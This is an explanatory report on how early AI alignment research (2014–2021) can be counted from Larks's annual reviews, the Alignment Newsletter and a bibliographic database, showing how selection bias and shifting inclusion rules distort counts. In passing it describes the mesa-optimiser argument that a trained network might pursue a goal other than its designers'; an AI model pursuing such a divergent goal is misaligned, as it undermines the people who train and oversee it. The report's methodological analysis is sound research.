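# Counting early alignment research from literature reviews and newsletters, 2014–2021

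## What is being counted, and what question is the count meant to answer?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing harm. AI alignment is the part that deals with making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Much of the work concerns future transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Between 2014 and 2021 the field was still small, and a few people kept records of what its researchers published: yearly literature reviews, a weekly newsletter with an accompanying spreadsheet, and a bibliographic database. Counting early alignment research means sorting the papers in those records by kind and comparing the numbers from year to year.

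The count is meant to help answer two questions. The first is how much of the safety research from 2014 to 2021 consisted of experiments on learned models, which are systems such as neural networks that acquire their behaviour from data. The second is whether researchers neglected such experiments in favour of theory, which people now dispute. "Neglect" can mean that experiments were absent, that they were a small share of the research, that there were too few given the opportunities, or that researchers paid them little attention. A count is direct evidence of whether experiments were absent and how large their share was. It helps much less in judging whether there were too few, because that depends on which experiments were worth doing at the time.

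*AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), a statistical survey of the field from the University of Zagreb, already recommended more concrete empirical work and more simulation environments and benchmarks for testing. This is weak evidence that such work was scarce, since surveys nearly always recommend more of something.

### Four kinds of research

Research counts as empirical machine learning safety work if it is meant to make AI systems safe and its main result comes from training, testing or inspecting learned models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, qualifies because its main result comes from training runs. People watched pairs of short clips of a program playing a video game or moving a simulated robot, and picked the clip they preferred. A model learned to predict their choices, and the program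 then trained to score well according to that model.

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on idealised agents, such as decision theory and logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted). In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Benjamin Levinstein and Nate Soares discuss a man who must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, knowing that Death has already predicted his choice and will be waiting in whichever city he picks. They ask which decision rule handles such cases well. They use thought experiments and formal decision rules, and train no models.

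Conceptual writing describes or analyses a problem mainly by ordinary argument. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that a trained network might itself come to search for ways of reaching a goal. They called such a network a mesa-optimiser, and argued that its goal might differ from the one its designers trained it on. Governance research deals with laws, institutions and strategy. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe looked for lessons about controlling powerful AI in the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.

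These kinds of paper differ in how researchers reached their results, which can't always be inferred from a paper's subject. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, is about machine learning throughout, but it sets out problems for other people to work on and reports no experiments of its own. The surviving records don't sort papers by method either. Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* divides papers into technical safety, which concerns the design and understanding of AI systems, and meta safety, which includes forecasting, governance and policy. Agent foundations and work on robustness both fall under technical safety, so the technical total could consist mostly of theoretical papers or mostly of experimental ones. None of the records has a column for "empirical", so anyone who wants to count empirical papers has to sort them by a rule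 of their own and state that rule.

### The organisations that recur

Five bodies come up again and again. The founding dates are those in *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology.

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and became the main home of agent foundations.
- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), at Oxford, dates from 2005. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom its staff worked on technical questions, strategy and governance.
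- The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2016 under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Its researchers study, among other things, how a machine can learn what people want by watching what they do.
- DeepMind, an AI company that Google owns, has had its own safety team since early in this period.
- OpenAI started in 2015, and its safety work picked up pace the following year.

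Researchers moved between these organisations. A news digest on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, reported that Jan Leike, from FHI, and Viktoriya Krakovna, one of the institute's founders, had joined DeepMind's safety team. Others left OpenAI in late 2020 or early 2021 to found the AI company Anthropic, while Christiano started the Alignment Research Center. A count by organisation therefore partly reflects where people happened to be working.

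Lists of public papers also omit any research MIRI withheld after late 2018, when it announced that it would keep its research private by default. A fall in MIRI's published output after that date could reflect less research or only less publishing, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the unpublished research was theory.

### Why use records made at the time?

Someone compiling a reading list in 2018 could not know which papers would look important five years later, but anyone recalling the period now does, and this affects what they remember. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, chatbots changed most people's idea of what AI is and which earlier research had proved fruitful. The 2017 paper on human preferences is well remembered partly because OpenAI later used a version of its method to train ChatGPT. Hindsight can also cause work to be overlooked. Many experiments of those years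 used game-playing programs or tiny grid worlds, which have little in common with a chatbot, and a researcher who entered the field in 2023 may never have come across them.

*Timeline of AI safety*, whose entries run past 2022, shows how much a retrospective summary can differ from a census. Its yearly highlights for 2014 to 2021 include two research papers: *Concrete Problems* and ARCHES, a research agenda that Andrew Critch and David Krueger published in 2020. Neither reports an experiment on a trained model. The compilers were looking for notable events and explain that they were more selective for the years from 2000 onward, which is reasonable in a chronology. But a reader who took the highlights for a sample of the field's papers would wrongly conclude that there was no empirical safety work in those eight years, when the 2017 paper is a counterexample.

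Some records were compiled sooner after the papers appeared than others. Riedel and Deibel released their database when its latest year was 2020, so they were looking back on the papers of 2016 about four years later. Their dates can also change. They date a preprint by its first appearance but switch to the journal's date once it is published there, so *Cheating Death in Damascus*, available since at least 2017, counts as a 2020 paper. Citation counts reflect even more hindsight because they keep growing for years after publication. Weighting the papers by citations would therefore bring back much of the hindsight that an old list helps avoid.

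### What the records were for

A list from the period is still not a neutral sample, because each compiler chose items to suit a purpose. Larks, a pseudonymous author, reviewed the year's alignment literature and compared charities to help readers decide where to donate. Riedel and Deibel also had donors in mind, and hoped that others would use their data to build a fuller review. An organisation's own publication list records what its staff have reported, and Riedel and Deibel warn that recent papers may be missing because their authors have not yet told management about them.

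The newsletter was for people who wanted to keep up with the field. *Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2018) describes it as a weekly publication with recent content relevant to AI alignment. Rohin Shah was a doctoral student at CHAI when the first issue went out on 9 April 2018. The feed for the audio version, Shah's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, lists issue 173 under 21 July 2022. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), the newsletter developed at the centre during 2018, and by September 2019 eight people were actively writing summaries for it. CHAI therefore hosted a newsletter that covered its own papers. This is not evidence of favouritism, but people tend to hear first about their colleagues' work.

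| Record | Compiler | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Annual alignment literature reviews | Larks | One for each year, 2016–2021 |
| Alignment Newsletter and its spreadsheet | Shah, later with others | April 2018 – July 2022 |
| TAI Safety Bibliographic Database | Riedel and Deibel | Fullest for 2016–2020 |
| Publication lists | Each organisation | Vary |

Figures for 2014 and 2015 are less reliable than those for later years. Larks had not begun reviewing the literature, the newsletter would not start for years, and Riedel and Deibel did not attempt full coverage of work from before 2016, partly because organisations often lacked complete records going that far back.

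### How two honest lists can disagree

Bibliometrics is the study of research through statistics on its publications, such as their number, authors, topics, and citation counts. Throughout, this report uses four terms that come from bibliometrics or are closely related to it.

- The corpus is the set of papers and posts from which someone makes a count.
- The inclusion rule is the stated test that decides whether an item enters the corpus.
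- Coverage is the fraction of the items meeting an inclusion rule that a source actually lists.
- Selection bias is the distortion that arises when a source covers some kinds of work more fully than others.

Suppose researchers publish 100 safety papers in a year, 40 of them empirical. A donor adviser who mostly reads the output of small charities lists 10 of the empirical papers and 40 of the others. An engineer who follows the machine learning conferences lists 32 of the empirical papers and 16 of the others. Both classify every paper correctly. The adviser's list is 20% empirical (10 of 50) and the engineer's is 67% empirical (32 of 48). Neither is close to the true share of 40%, although each list covers about half the field.

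The error comes from the unevenness of the coverage. In general:

ratio of empirical to other papers in the list = ratio in the whole field × (coverage of empirical papers ÷ coverage of other papers)

In the field, the ratio of empirical papers to the rest is 40 to 60, or about 0.67. The adviser's list covers 25% of the empirical papers and 67% of the rest, which multiplies the ratio by 0.375, to 0.25. The engineer's list covers 80% and 27%, which triples the ratio to 2. A list containing only a tenth of each kind would have given the right ratio, so a long list is not automatically better than a short one. A lopsided list can still get the direction of a trend right if it is lopsided to the same degree every year. In practice, nobody has the complete set of papers, so the two coverage figures are unknown.

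Coverage can only be judged against an inclusion rule, and compilers have used very different ones. Two surveys that both run to the end of 2019 illustrate this, though one starts much earlier. In *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, Shah wrote that he had barely covered interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) or adversarial examples (inputs designed to fool a model) because he had not been following those fields. He also focused on articles with some conceptual insight, and left out or only briefly linked to papers that mainly improved scores on important measures. Both choices tend to exclude experimental work, so the empirical share of his review is probably lower than it would be in a wider selection.

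Juric and colleagues searched three academic databases for papers in eleven areas, from value alignment to fairness and privacy, and collected papers from 1985 to 2019. In their results, interpretability, including explainable AI, was the largest source of growth in the field, and "machine learning" was the most common keyword among research tools and techniques, with 3,052 papers. Papers with that keyword did not necessarily have an experiment as their main result, and Juric and colleagues acknowledge that they did not read everything they counted. They also note that a considerable amount of interesting work never reached peer-reviewed outlets, and that some of it existed only in blog posts and their comments. Their method would tend to miss that material, which included a good deal of conceptual writing.

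Much of what they gathered had little to do with transformative AI (TAI). They attribute the growth mainly to near-term uses in transport, medicine, robotics and similar fields. Riedel and Deibel would have excluded much of this work, because they leave out any paper that its authors would probably have written even without concern about TAI. That rule excludes most papers on adversarial examples, however experimental they are, so the empirical share can fall even if researchers run just as many experiments.

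## What did the annual literature reviews record?

Larks wrote six reviews of AI safety research, one for each year from 2016 to 2021, to help donors choose between organisations. He compared his role to that of GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, and to that of a securities analyst, who studies companies for investors. For each organisation, he read what it had published that year, compared this with its budget, and estimated how long its savings would last.

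Because the reviews were for donors, an organisation that didn't want donations could get much less space. In 2017 CHAI was not looking for money, so Larks discussed only two of its papers. FHI asked him not to include it that year. He wrote that it had produced an impressive list of publications, but described only two. In one, William Saunders and colleagues trained a model to block catastrophic actions by a program learning to play Atari games, and concluded that their approach would not scale up. A count based on the 2017 review would include very little research from either institution, however much their staff had done.

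Larks compared output with budgets but never used a formula to do so, and the 2021 figures suggest he was right not to. In his review, MIRI had four entries and spent about $7.5 million, while CHAI had twelve entries and spent $1.25 million. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a small organization that writes mostly about ethics and policy, had six entries and spent $415,000. Spending per entry was about $1.9 million for MIRI, $104,000 for CHAI and $69,000 for GCRI. But MIRI kept most of its research private, CHAI published far more than Larks listed, and one of GCRI's six entries was a statement condemning the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

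### How the reviews changed

The reviews became much broader over the six years. Larks sent drafts to six organisations for comment in 2016 and to 22 in 2021. In 2018 he added several groups and read more widely. Counts from different years therefore come from sets of work chosen in different ways, which could create trends that did not exist in the field.

For example, anyone who counted only the entries under named organisations would find more company research in the later reviews, even if the companies' output had stayed the same. In 2016 Larks gave OpenAI a short paragraph, because it apparently had $1 billion pledged and he doubted that it was the best use of extra donations. DeepMind had no section. In 2017 neither company had a section. Larks called *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* possibly his favourite paper of that year, but he discussed it under related work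 by other parties because it came from OpenAI and DeepMind. By 2021 both companies had sections.

Larks also became more willing to include blog posts. In 2016 he concentrated on published articles. In 2017 MIRI told him that some of its main achievements were posts on its agent foundations forum, including a solution to a problem about how game-playing agents can stably model one another. He decided not to credit such work until the researchers wrote it up as papers, and acknowledged that MIRI would look much more productive to anyone who disagreed with him. By 2020 the MIRI section consisted of three forum posts, two of them on agent foundations. Under his 2017 rule he would probably have credited MIRI for none of them. The later reviews therefore cover theory more completely than the early ones, and comparing the years directly would understate how much theory there was in 2017.

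Assigning entries to years is also awkward. Larks put the coming year in the titles of the first two reviews, so the reviews of 2017 and 2018 research both have 2018 in their titles. He wrote before the end of December, so he moved the reporting window back by a month, and the 2021 review covers 1 December 2020 to 30 November 2021. The 2020 review also includes a paper from the end of 2019 that he had missed the first time, and the list of sources for 2021 includes an item dated November 2019.

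Larks compiled his bibliographies differently in different years, so anyone comparing the number of items in 2017 and 2021 would first have to clean both lists by hand. The 2017 bibliography has 65 items, including his own previous review, a spoof in the style of G. K. Chesterton, and a paper on microscope images of cells that he does not discuss by name. In 2021 he listed only items that had their own paragraph in the review. That list has more than a hundred items, including a podcast, a report by the UN Secretary-General, and the announcement of a prize. A paper on reputation in international crises appears twice.

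Larks came closest to stating an inclusion rule in 2020. He said he had tried to summarise, at least briefly, organisations' work that was primarily about AI or general strategy on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future). He said he had applied this test subjectively and imperfectly, mostly by asking himself whether a piece seemed relevant, so another person could not reproduce his corpus from that description.

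### What the tags can tell a counter

In 2020 and 2021, Larks gave each paper a hashtag so that readers could search for a topic across organisations. He listed 19 tags in 2020 and 21 in 2021, and called them "un-scientifically-chosen" both times. The 2016 and 2017 reviews have no tags.

Only nine tags are on both lists: #AgentFoundations, #Amplification, #Capabilities, #Ethics, #Forecasting, #IRL, #Overview, #Strategy and #ValueLearning. IRL is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want from how they behave. Amplification covers methods for using AI to help people supervise AI. Some of the other changes look like renaming, such as #Transparency to #Interpretability and #Politics to #Policy. But #RL, for reinforcement learning, disappeared from the 2021 list without an obvious replacement, and the 2021 list has both #NearTerm and #ShortTerm. Larks also used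 #Careers, which is on neither list. A year-by-year chart of the tags would therefore partly reflect changes in his vocabulary.

The tags also mix subjects, such as #Interpretability, with genres, such as #Overview and #Fiction. Papers generally got one tag each, so a survey of interpretability could go under either #Interpretability or #Overview.

Even a subject tag is a poor guide to method. In 2021 Larks gave the tag #Interpretability to both *Curve Circuits* and MIRI's announcement of a prize for writing training data. In *Curve Circuits*, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI worked out what the curve-detecting neurons in an image network do and rebuilt that part of the network from their description. Under #IRL he put Michael Cohen and colleagues' proofs about an imitator that asks its teacher for help when it is unsure, and an experimental paper by David Lindner and colleagues on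 inferring people's preferences from how they have left their surroundings. He gave the tag #Other to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions, and to a paper on whether the universe can contain infinite value.

#AgentFoundations is more useful, because it at least names one of the categories in dispute. But Larks didn't define it, and he used it for *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, a CHAI paper with a simple mathematical model of a robot whose instructions leave out some of the things people value. Someone else might well have called that value learning.

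### Why large groups are under-represented

The biggest gap in Larks's coverage was CHAI and the academics associated with it, whose output he described as "under-stated by my survey". He explained that he would have covered all the work of a small organisation with a single report, but for CHAI he covered a sample of the pieces that interested him most.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in one year a large university group publishes 60 papers, 45 of them experimental, and six small institutes publish 30 papers in total, three of them experimental. A reviewer lists all the institutes' papers but has time for only 12 from the university group, and chooses a representative 12, nine of them experimental.

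| | Papers published | Experimental | Papers listed | Experimental papers listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 60 | 45 | 12 | 9 |
| Six small institutes | 30 | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Total | 90 | 48 (53%) | 42 | 12 (29%) |

The experimental share falls from 53% to 29%, even though the reviewer has no preference for theory and classifies everything correctly. If the reviewer also finds experiments a little dull and picks six instead of nine, the share falls to 21%.

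The effect on trends can be worse. Suppose the large group doubles its output the following year, to 120 papers with 90 experiments, and nothing else changes. The true share rises to 62%, but the reviewer still has time for only 12 of that group's papers, so the share in the review stays at 29%.

The count can be partly corrected if the large group's total is known. Each of the 12 listed papers then counts as five published ones, so the nine listed experiments count as 45, which restores the correct total of 48. But this works only if the listed papers are representative of the group, and Larks did not try to make them so. He said he had concentrated on what seemed to him the top pieces, because academic groups also produced work that was less relevant.

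Larks's choices for CHAI varied a good deal from year to year. In 2020 he listed ten items and tagged five of them #Overview, #Textbook or #Strategy, although he described CHAI as a group that did research oriented towards machine learning. The five included a popular book and the fourth edition of a well-known AI textbook. In 2021 he listed twelve items. Only one was an overview and one a set of scenarios, while several of the others report training or inspecting neural networks. Larks chose a handful of items each year from what he called a huge quantity of research, so his lists are not enough to show that CHAI turned from surveys to experiments in 2021.

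DeepMind had even fewer entries relative to its size. Its 2021 section has three, half as many as GCRI's: one on agents that can handle many different games, one on filtering offensive text from language models, and one on theories of justice. Larks put joint papers under the first author's organisation, so some research by DeepMind staff appears in other sections. This avoids counting a paper twice, but it makes the DeepMind section a poor measure of how much safety research its staff did.

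The reviews did not always cover small organisations fully either. A reader pointed out that neither the 2020 nor the 2021 review mentioned infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of how an agent can reason when its picture of the world is incomplete, which MIRI had named as one of its two most interesting pieces of public work in 2020. Larks replied that he might add it if he had time. After the 2020 review, a representative of AI Impacts, a small group that studies when and how advanced AI might arrive, directed readers to the group's website for a more representative list of its year's work. The reviews under-represent theory by omitting infra-Bayesianism, but on balance they probably still under-represent experiments, because the gaps in their coverage of CHAI and the companies are likely to be much larger.

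### How Larks's opinions affected the selection

In his methodology sections, Larks said he asked whether researchers with no concern about safety would have produced each paper anyway, and that he preferred to fund work only safety researchers would do. Agent foundations did very well by this standard. When MIRI announced in 2016 that it would do more machine learning work, he thought this was possibly a mistake, because mainstream researchers could do such work more easily than they could do agent foundations. He also conceded that year that mainstream researchers had generally not done it. His remark is useful for judging how neglected the work was, because he had just spent a good deal of time reading the field's papers.

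This preference affected his verdicts on the organisations he covered more than his lists of their work. It had a greater effect on which outside papers he mentioned. In 2017 he welcomed about 95 papers that had taken up the problems set out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, more than that year's entire bibliography contained. He described one of them, a method by Kunal Menda and colleagues that lets a program explore while staying close to an expert's behaviour. He then said that he did not want to give too much credit to research that improved "local" safety without addressing the larger problems, because it probably hastened the arrival of unsafe AI. He wrote that there were many such papers and that he would not name them.

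These papers are probably the largest group of experiments missing from the early reviews. *Concrete Problems* is about accidents in machine learning systems, so many of the 95 papers were likely experimental. It is less clear how many count as safety research. Some may have cited *Concrete Problems* only in passing, and a motive-based rule like Riedel and Deibel's might exclude a large part of the 95.

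Larks thought research less valuable if it also made AI more capable, but he sometimes included it. In 2021 he listed OpenAI's paper on Codex, a language model that writes computer code, though he remarked that it looked rather like capabilities research. He also included DeepMind's paper on game-playing agents, which he tagged #Capabilities. Both papers report many experiments, so counting every experimental entry as safety research would overstate the amount of empirical safety work in those two sections.

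He wanted researchers to write papers, because outsiders found loose collections of posts hard to assess, but he thought peer review was extremely bad at weeding out poor research on AI safety. He also complained that it could obscure what a paper was for. Cohen and colleagues explained in a blog post that their work on imitation was about mesa-optimisers, but the word "mesa" appears nowhere in the paper. A search of academic databases for the field's own vocabulary will miss such papers, whether theoretical or experimental.

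Larks usually didn't mention papers he considered weak, such as those that amount to saying a machine should simply learn ethics from data. This probably excluded some conceptual writing and some thin experiments, but he gave no figures for either. He also said that, as a non-expert, he found non-technical writing easier to understand and evaluate, although he considered technical work much more valuable. He may therefore have included non-technical pieces more readily.

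His policy was to give little credit for research he couldn't read, since a group that claimed to be doing valuable secret work might be doing nothing. This mostly affected MIRI. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research programmes it had started in 2017 had been disappointing and that it was winding them down, and most of its engineering staff left. MIRI had employed engineers, which suggests that some of its private research involved building and running software.

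Larks praised experimental work as well as theory. In 2021 the papers he called excellent included the experimental *Curve Circuits*, Cohen and colleagues' proofs, a MIRI paper on causal inference and a legal paper on competition law. In 2016, though, the five papers he considered most valuable were *Concrete Problems* and four theoretical papers. Three of those four came wholly or partly from MIRI, including *Logical Induction*, which addresses logical uncertainty by imagining a market in which traders bet on unproved statements.

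He also disclosed his personal connections. He had interned at MIRI when it was still the Singularity Institute, and in 2017 he had friends at every organisation he reviewed except GCRI. He advised readers who worried about bias to give GCRI extra weight. By 2021 he had so many conflicts of interest, some of which he could not reveal, that he told readers to assume he might have one with any organisation in the review. Outsiders cannot adjust a count for the conflicts he kept private.

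### A review arranged by topic

Rohin Shah's *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* groups work by topic rather than by organisation. It covers public work from 2019 and some from 2018, in a short version of about 1,600 words and a long version of about 8,300. The short version, which another forum user reposted as *AI Alignment 2018-2019 Review*, starts with the basic arguments for thinking that AI is dangerous, such as the claim that a system that optimises hard for a goal will produce extreme outcomes that ordinary engineering can't handle. Shah intended the short version only to give a sense of the topics under discussion, so it is of little use for counting papers.

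Arranging a review by topic removes one source of distortion, because Shah did not have to consider whether an organisation wanted donations and could include papers from large laboratories on the same terms as those from small charities. But the gaps in his review are harder to correct for. If Larks listed 12 of a group's 60 papers, someone can look up the total and estimate what is missing. Where Shah barely covered a whole field, as with interpretability, the few papers he included are not enough to estimate the rest.

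Larks thought Shah's review was an excellent resource for learning what people had been working on, rather than for deciding which organisation to donate to. For counting purposes, that fairly describes how Shah's review differs from Larks's own. Larks also listed Shah's review among CHAI's ten entries for 2020, so merging the two records without removing it would count a survey of other people's papers as another piece of research.

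### The last reviews

The essay *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* says that Larks evaluated a large fraction of the year's alignment research. It praises him most for drawing general conclusions from that research about how the field was changing and where donors might give. The essay gives no figure for the total amount of research, so "a large fraction" cannot be used to estimate the review's coverage.

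In the discussion that followed, one participant said that most strategy write-ups were not very enlightening in practice, while technical ones quite often advanced people's understanding. Larks similarly wrote in his methodology sections that many strategy papers added little, but he continued to list large numbers of them because the organisations he covered kept producing them.

The 2021 review was the last, although Larks did not present it as the end of the series and advertised for a research assistant to help with the next one. He explained that there was more to cover each year and that he had less time, so he was spending more of it collecting scattered information and less on analysis. This is the most likely reason he stopped.

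Larks had also noticed that the best research was increasingly coming from companies such as DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, where small donors could do little. Anthropic's first publication missed the 2021 review by a day, and he held it over for a 2022 review that never appeared.

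## What did the Alignment Newsletter record?

Rohin Shah wrote the Alignment Newsletter for researchers who wanted to know what had just come out, whereas Larks summarized a year at a time for donors. The newsletter grew out of a seminar at CHAI, where someone suggested that members take turns finding and sharing new papers. As Shah recalled in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019), he was already collecting papers for himself, so he volunteered to do the whole job. He tested the newsletter on his colleagues for a little under two months before sending the first public issue to himself and one test recipient.

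The spreadsheet is older than the public newsletter. Shah kept it as a private database of his reading and wrote a script that turned new entries into an email. In 2019 he told readers to think of him as someone who maintained a giant spreadsheet of alignment papers and sent out a weekly list of changes. The spreadsheet contains everything in the newsletter and a few other papers. It is much easier to count from than Larks's reviews because the items already have categories and a column added in 2018 lists who wrote each summary.

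### What an entry looks like

Shah's *Alignment Newsletter #28* (2018), published on 15 October, shows the early format. Apart from news, it has 22 items: ten under technical AI alignment, three under strategy and policy, and nine under "Other progress in AI", which covers general machine learning. One of the nine is BERT, Google's language model. Shah covered such work because he thought alignment researchers needed a good picture of how machine learning was developing. A count of safety papers has to exclude these nine items, which are about two-fifths of the 22.

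A full entry gives the title, the authors and a summary, often followed by a separately labelled opinion. For example, Shah summarised a paper by Andreea Bobu and colleagues under "Learning human intent" but gave no opinion on it. The paper is about a robot that works out what a person wants from the person's corrections. If the person's true aim is not among those the robot is considering, the corrections will look like noise, and the robot can use this to detect the mismatch. Bobu and colleagues tested the idea with real people correcting a robotic arm.

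Half of the 22 items have a title and a link but no summary. By the fourth trial issue, Shah had found that he could not summarise everything he collected, so he began sending some links on their own. Counting summaries therefore gives a much lower total than counting items for the same issue.

The headings also don't reliably show which method a work used. Issue 28 has four items under adversarial examples, verification and robustness, which sound like experimental subjects. One is an experiment on training an image classifier when some of the training pictures don't belong to any of the right classes. The others are a position paper, a survey and an interview, although the interview comes with a link to a technical paper. In the same issue, Shah put Stuart Armstrong's theoretical post about predictions that change the thing they predict under "Miscellaneous", so someone who counted only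 the agent foundations heading as theory would miss it.

Issues from 2021 look different. Number 149, from that spring, summarizes all five of its items, not counting news and a note on editorial policy. Two are blog posts by Paul Christiano. One describes an easier version of the alignment problem, in which no small number of an AI's decisions can do much harm, and the other is about finding simple algorithms that solve even exotic problems, such as a system interfering with its own training. The third item is the paper by David Lindner and colleagues that Larks tagged #IRL. Shah, a co-author, put it under "Learning human intent" and described its experiments with simulated robots. The fourth is a robotics paper on retraining a system for a new task. The fifth, listed under other progress in AI, measures how much computation it takes to play the board game Hex well on boards of different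 sizes.

### How Shah chose what to include

The newsletter could cover only what Shah came across. In 2019 he was finding papers through other newsletters, blogs, Twitter and Arxiv Sanity, a website that helps people sort through new preprints. He complained that Twitter was showing him more attention-grabbing material and less academic work, and that Arxiv Sanity, his main source of academic papers, had basically stopped working for him. He asked readers for other ways to find papers, and said that if the trouble went on he might summarise academic papers that interested him instead of the most recent ones. These problems would not have affected blog posts on the forums he already read. A drop in academic entries around that time could therefore have come from these technical problems rather than from researchers writing fewer papers.

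He then had to think the item worth reporting. He said in 2021 that he generally summarised an article only if it contained a conceptually new idea that had not been in the newsletter before, with decent evidence that the idea was true, useful or worth considering. He also looked for some way it might help an alignment researcher. He said he might include a replication if he had doubted the original result, but usually wouldn't.

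This rule favors theory over experimental work, because much experimental research repeats a result, tests a known method in a new setting or makes such a method work somewhat better. Shah gave the example of learning from human feedback, where small advances could be very important and still not worth telling other researchers about. He applied an even stricter test to the highlights at the top of each issue, choosing articles that most technical alignment researchers would find useful to read. He said a paper with all the practical tricks needed to make learning from feedback work would probably fail this test, because many of those researchers did not build such systems.

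Finally, he needed time to write the item up. In 2019 each issue took him about 15 hours, and he estimated he had spent 700 to 800 hours on the newsletter in its first year. By August of that year he was well behind, and wrote in *Call for contributors to the Alignment Newsletter* (Shah, 2019) that he had more than 100 articles he would probably want to send out but hadn't got round to. That backlog is about as large as Larks's whole list of sources for 2021.

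His published opinions don't reliably show which research he thought poor, because he decided at the start not to publish strong criticism of particular papers. He made that choice partly because he expected that talking to a paper's authors would improve his view of it about 90% of the time. He put his harshest comments in a private version for CHAI and removed them from the public one.

### What he left out of agent foundations

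In 2019 Shah wanted the spreadsheet to become a fairly comprehensive database of the safety literature. He said it was not one yet because it had no content from before 2018 and because he often did not cover good agent foundations work, which he found hard to understand. He thought the spreadsheet was pretty good for the subfields he knew best. When a reader asked for yearly summaries, he suggested finding the most interesting papers in the annual literature review and looking them up in the spreadsheet. He said one advantage of this was that the review might include an agent foundations paper he had not summarised.

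The autumn 2018 issues show how this affected the record. Issues 27 and 28 have 26 items under technical alignment. Four of these are under agent foundations, and all four are links without summaries. Eleven of the 26 items have summaries, so agent foundations makes up 15% of the items but none of the summaries. This slightly exaggerates the gap, because one of the summaries, listed under technical agendas, is of "The Rocket Alignment Problem", in which Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI explained the thinking behind MIRI's theoretical work.

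Shah later stopped including links without summaries because hardly anyone seemed to click on them. If he had kept treating agent foundations as he did in those two issues, the category would have disappeared from the newsletter even if MIRI had published the same work.

Shah still covered agent foundations in the newsletter's later years. He titled a 2020 issue after Cartesian frames, a mathematical way of dividing the world into an agent and its surroundings, and a 2021 issue after finite factored sets, a mathematical approach to working out what causes what. The Cartesian frames issue covered only that topic. He also wrote a long summary of infra-Bayesianism, the theory that Larks's reader found missing from the reviews. A count of items gives a theory that fills an issue the same weight as a link to a robotics paper. For agent foundations, the number of entries may therefore understate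 the attention Shah gave the subject in the newsletter's later years, as well as the amount of research in the earlier ones.

### Why the entries cannot be read as a time series

Shah was fairly new to the field when he started the newsletter, and his views on alignment changed every few months until they settled after the first year. At first he tried to cover most of the good work in a small set of subfields, especially reward learning, in which a system learns what people want it to do. By April 2021 he was choosing articles partly by how well they agreed with his own understanding of alignment, and he was summarising fewer per issue than two years earlier, although the field was producing more. He said that other researchers would probably choose quite a different set, particularly of academic papers, and that the newsletter had become a worse guide to what the field was doing.

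| Issue | Items, excluding news | Items with a summary | Items under agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 (October 2018) | 22 | 11 | 1 |
| 149 (spring 2021) | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 162 (2021) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 172 (July 2022) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four issues fit Shah's description, though they are far too few to measure a trend. Their contents could also vary considerably within a year. Two of the five items in issue 149 are robotics experiments, while issue 162 has no experimental papers but includes two proposals for experiments. Daniel Ziegler set out what a project would need to test ways of getting good answers from a model that knows more than its supervisors, and Evan Hubinger proposed a game in which one player hides a flaw in a model and another has to find it. A count of experimental papers would not reflect Shah's clear interest in experiments that month.

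His change of policy could also have altered the balance between experiments and theory. In 2021 he still tried to cover almost every good new paper or post that directly discussed AI alignment, but he relied on quick guesses about work that was merely relevant to it and left many good articles of that kind unsummarized. Unlike most conceptual posts, many experimental papers on robots or image classifiers aren't presented as alignment work.

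Suppose that research doubles between two years, from 100 experimental papers and 50 conceptual ones to 200 experimental and 100 conceptual. In the first year, an editor covers 60% of the experimental papers and 50% of the conceptual ones. By the second year he is more selective, especially about experiments, and covers 10% of the experimental papers and 40% of the conceptual ones.

| | Experimental papers published | Conceptual papers published | Experimental papers listed | Conceptual papers listed | Experimental share of list |
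|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 50 | 60 | 25 | 71% |
| Second year | 200 | 100 | 20 | 40 | 33% |

The list shrinks from 85 papers to 60 while the field doubles. Experiments fall from a large majority of the list to a third of it, although they make up 67% of the field in both years. Nobody knows the newsletter's real coverage figures, so these numbers show only that the editor's choices could account for all of such a fall. Given the rules Shah described, though, those choices were more likely to lower the share of experiments than to raise it.

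New contributors could push the figures the other way. Richard Ngo began writing summaries on a variety of topics in September 2018, and Dan Hendrycks joined soon afterwards to cover robustness and uncertainty. Shah admitted in *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* that he did not follow adversarial examples closely. Hendrycks wrote both summaries under adversarial examples in his first issue, and both under adversarial examples and robustness in the next. One of the first two covered a paper by Aleksander Madry and colleagues on training networks to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to an image. Hendrycks called the paper seminal, and other researchers had already tested its defence and published follow-up work. He was partly catching up on existing literature, so a rise in robustness entries after autumn 2018 may reflect only his joining the newsletter, not an increase in research.

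Someone counting entries can use the column of summarisers' names to make a partial check, by leaving out Hendrycks's entries and seeing whether the count still rises. The result would probably be a little too low for the later period, because Shah might have covered some of those papers if Hendrycks had not. Bare links are harder to deal with, since a blank in the column stands for Shah.

The newsletter's schedule also changed, to every two weeks in the summer of 2019. Shah had forgotten this by April 2021, when he wondered why he had reached only issue 145 and not 157. A chart of entries per month would show a dip in the middle of 2019, even though Shah had a backlog of more than 100 articles at the time and thought that more research was coming out.

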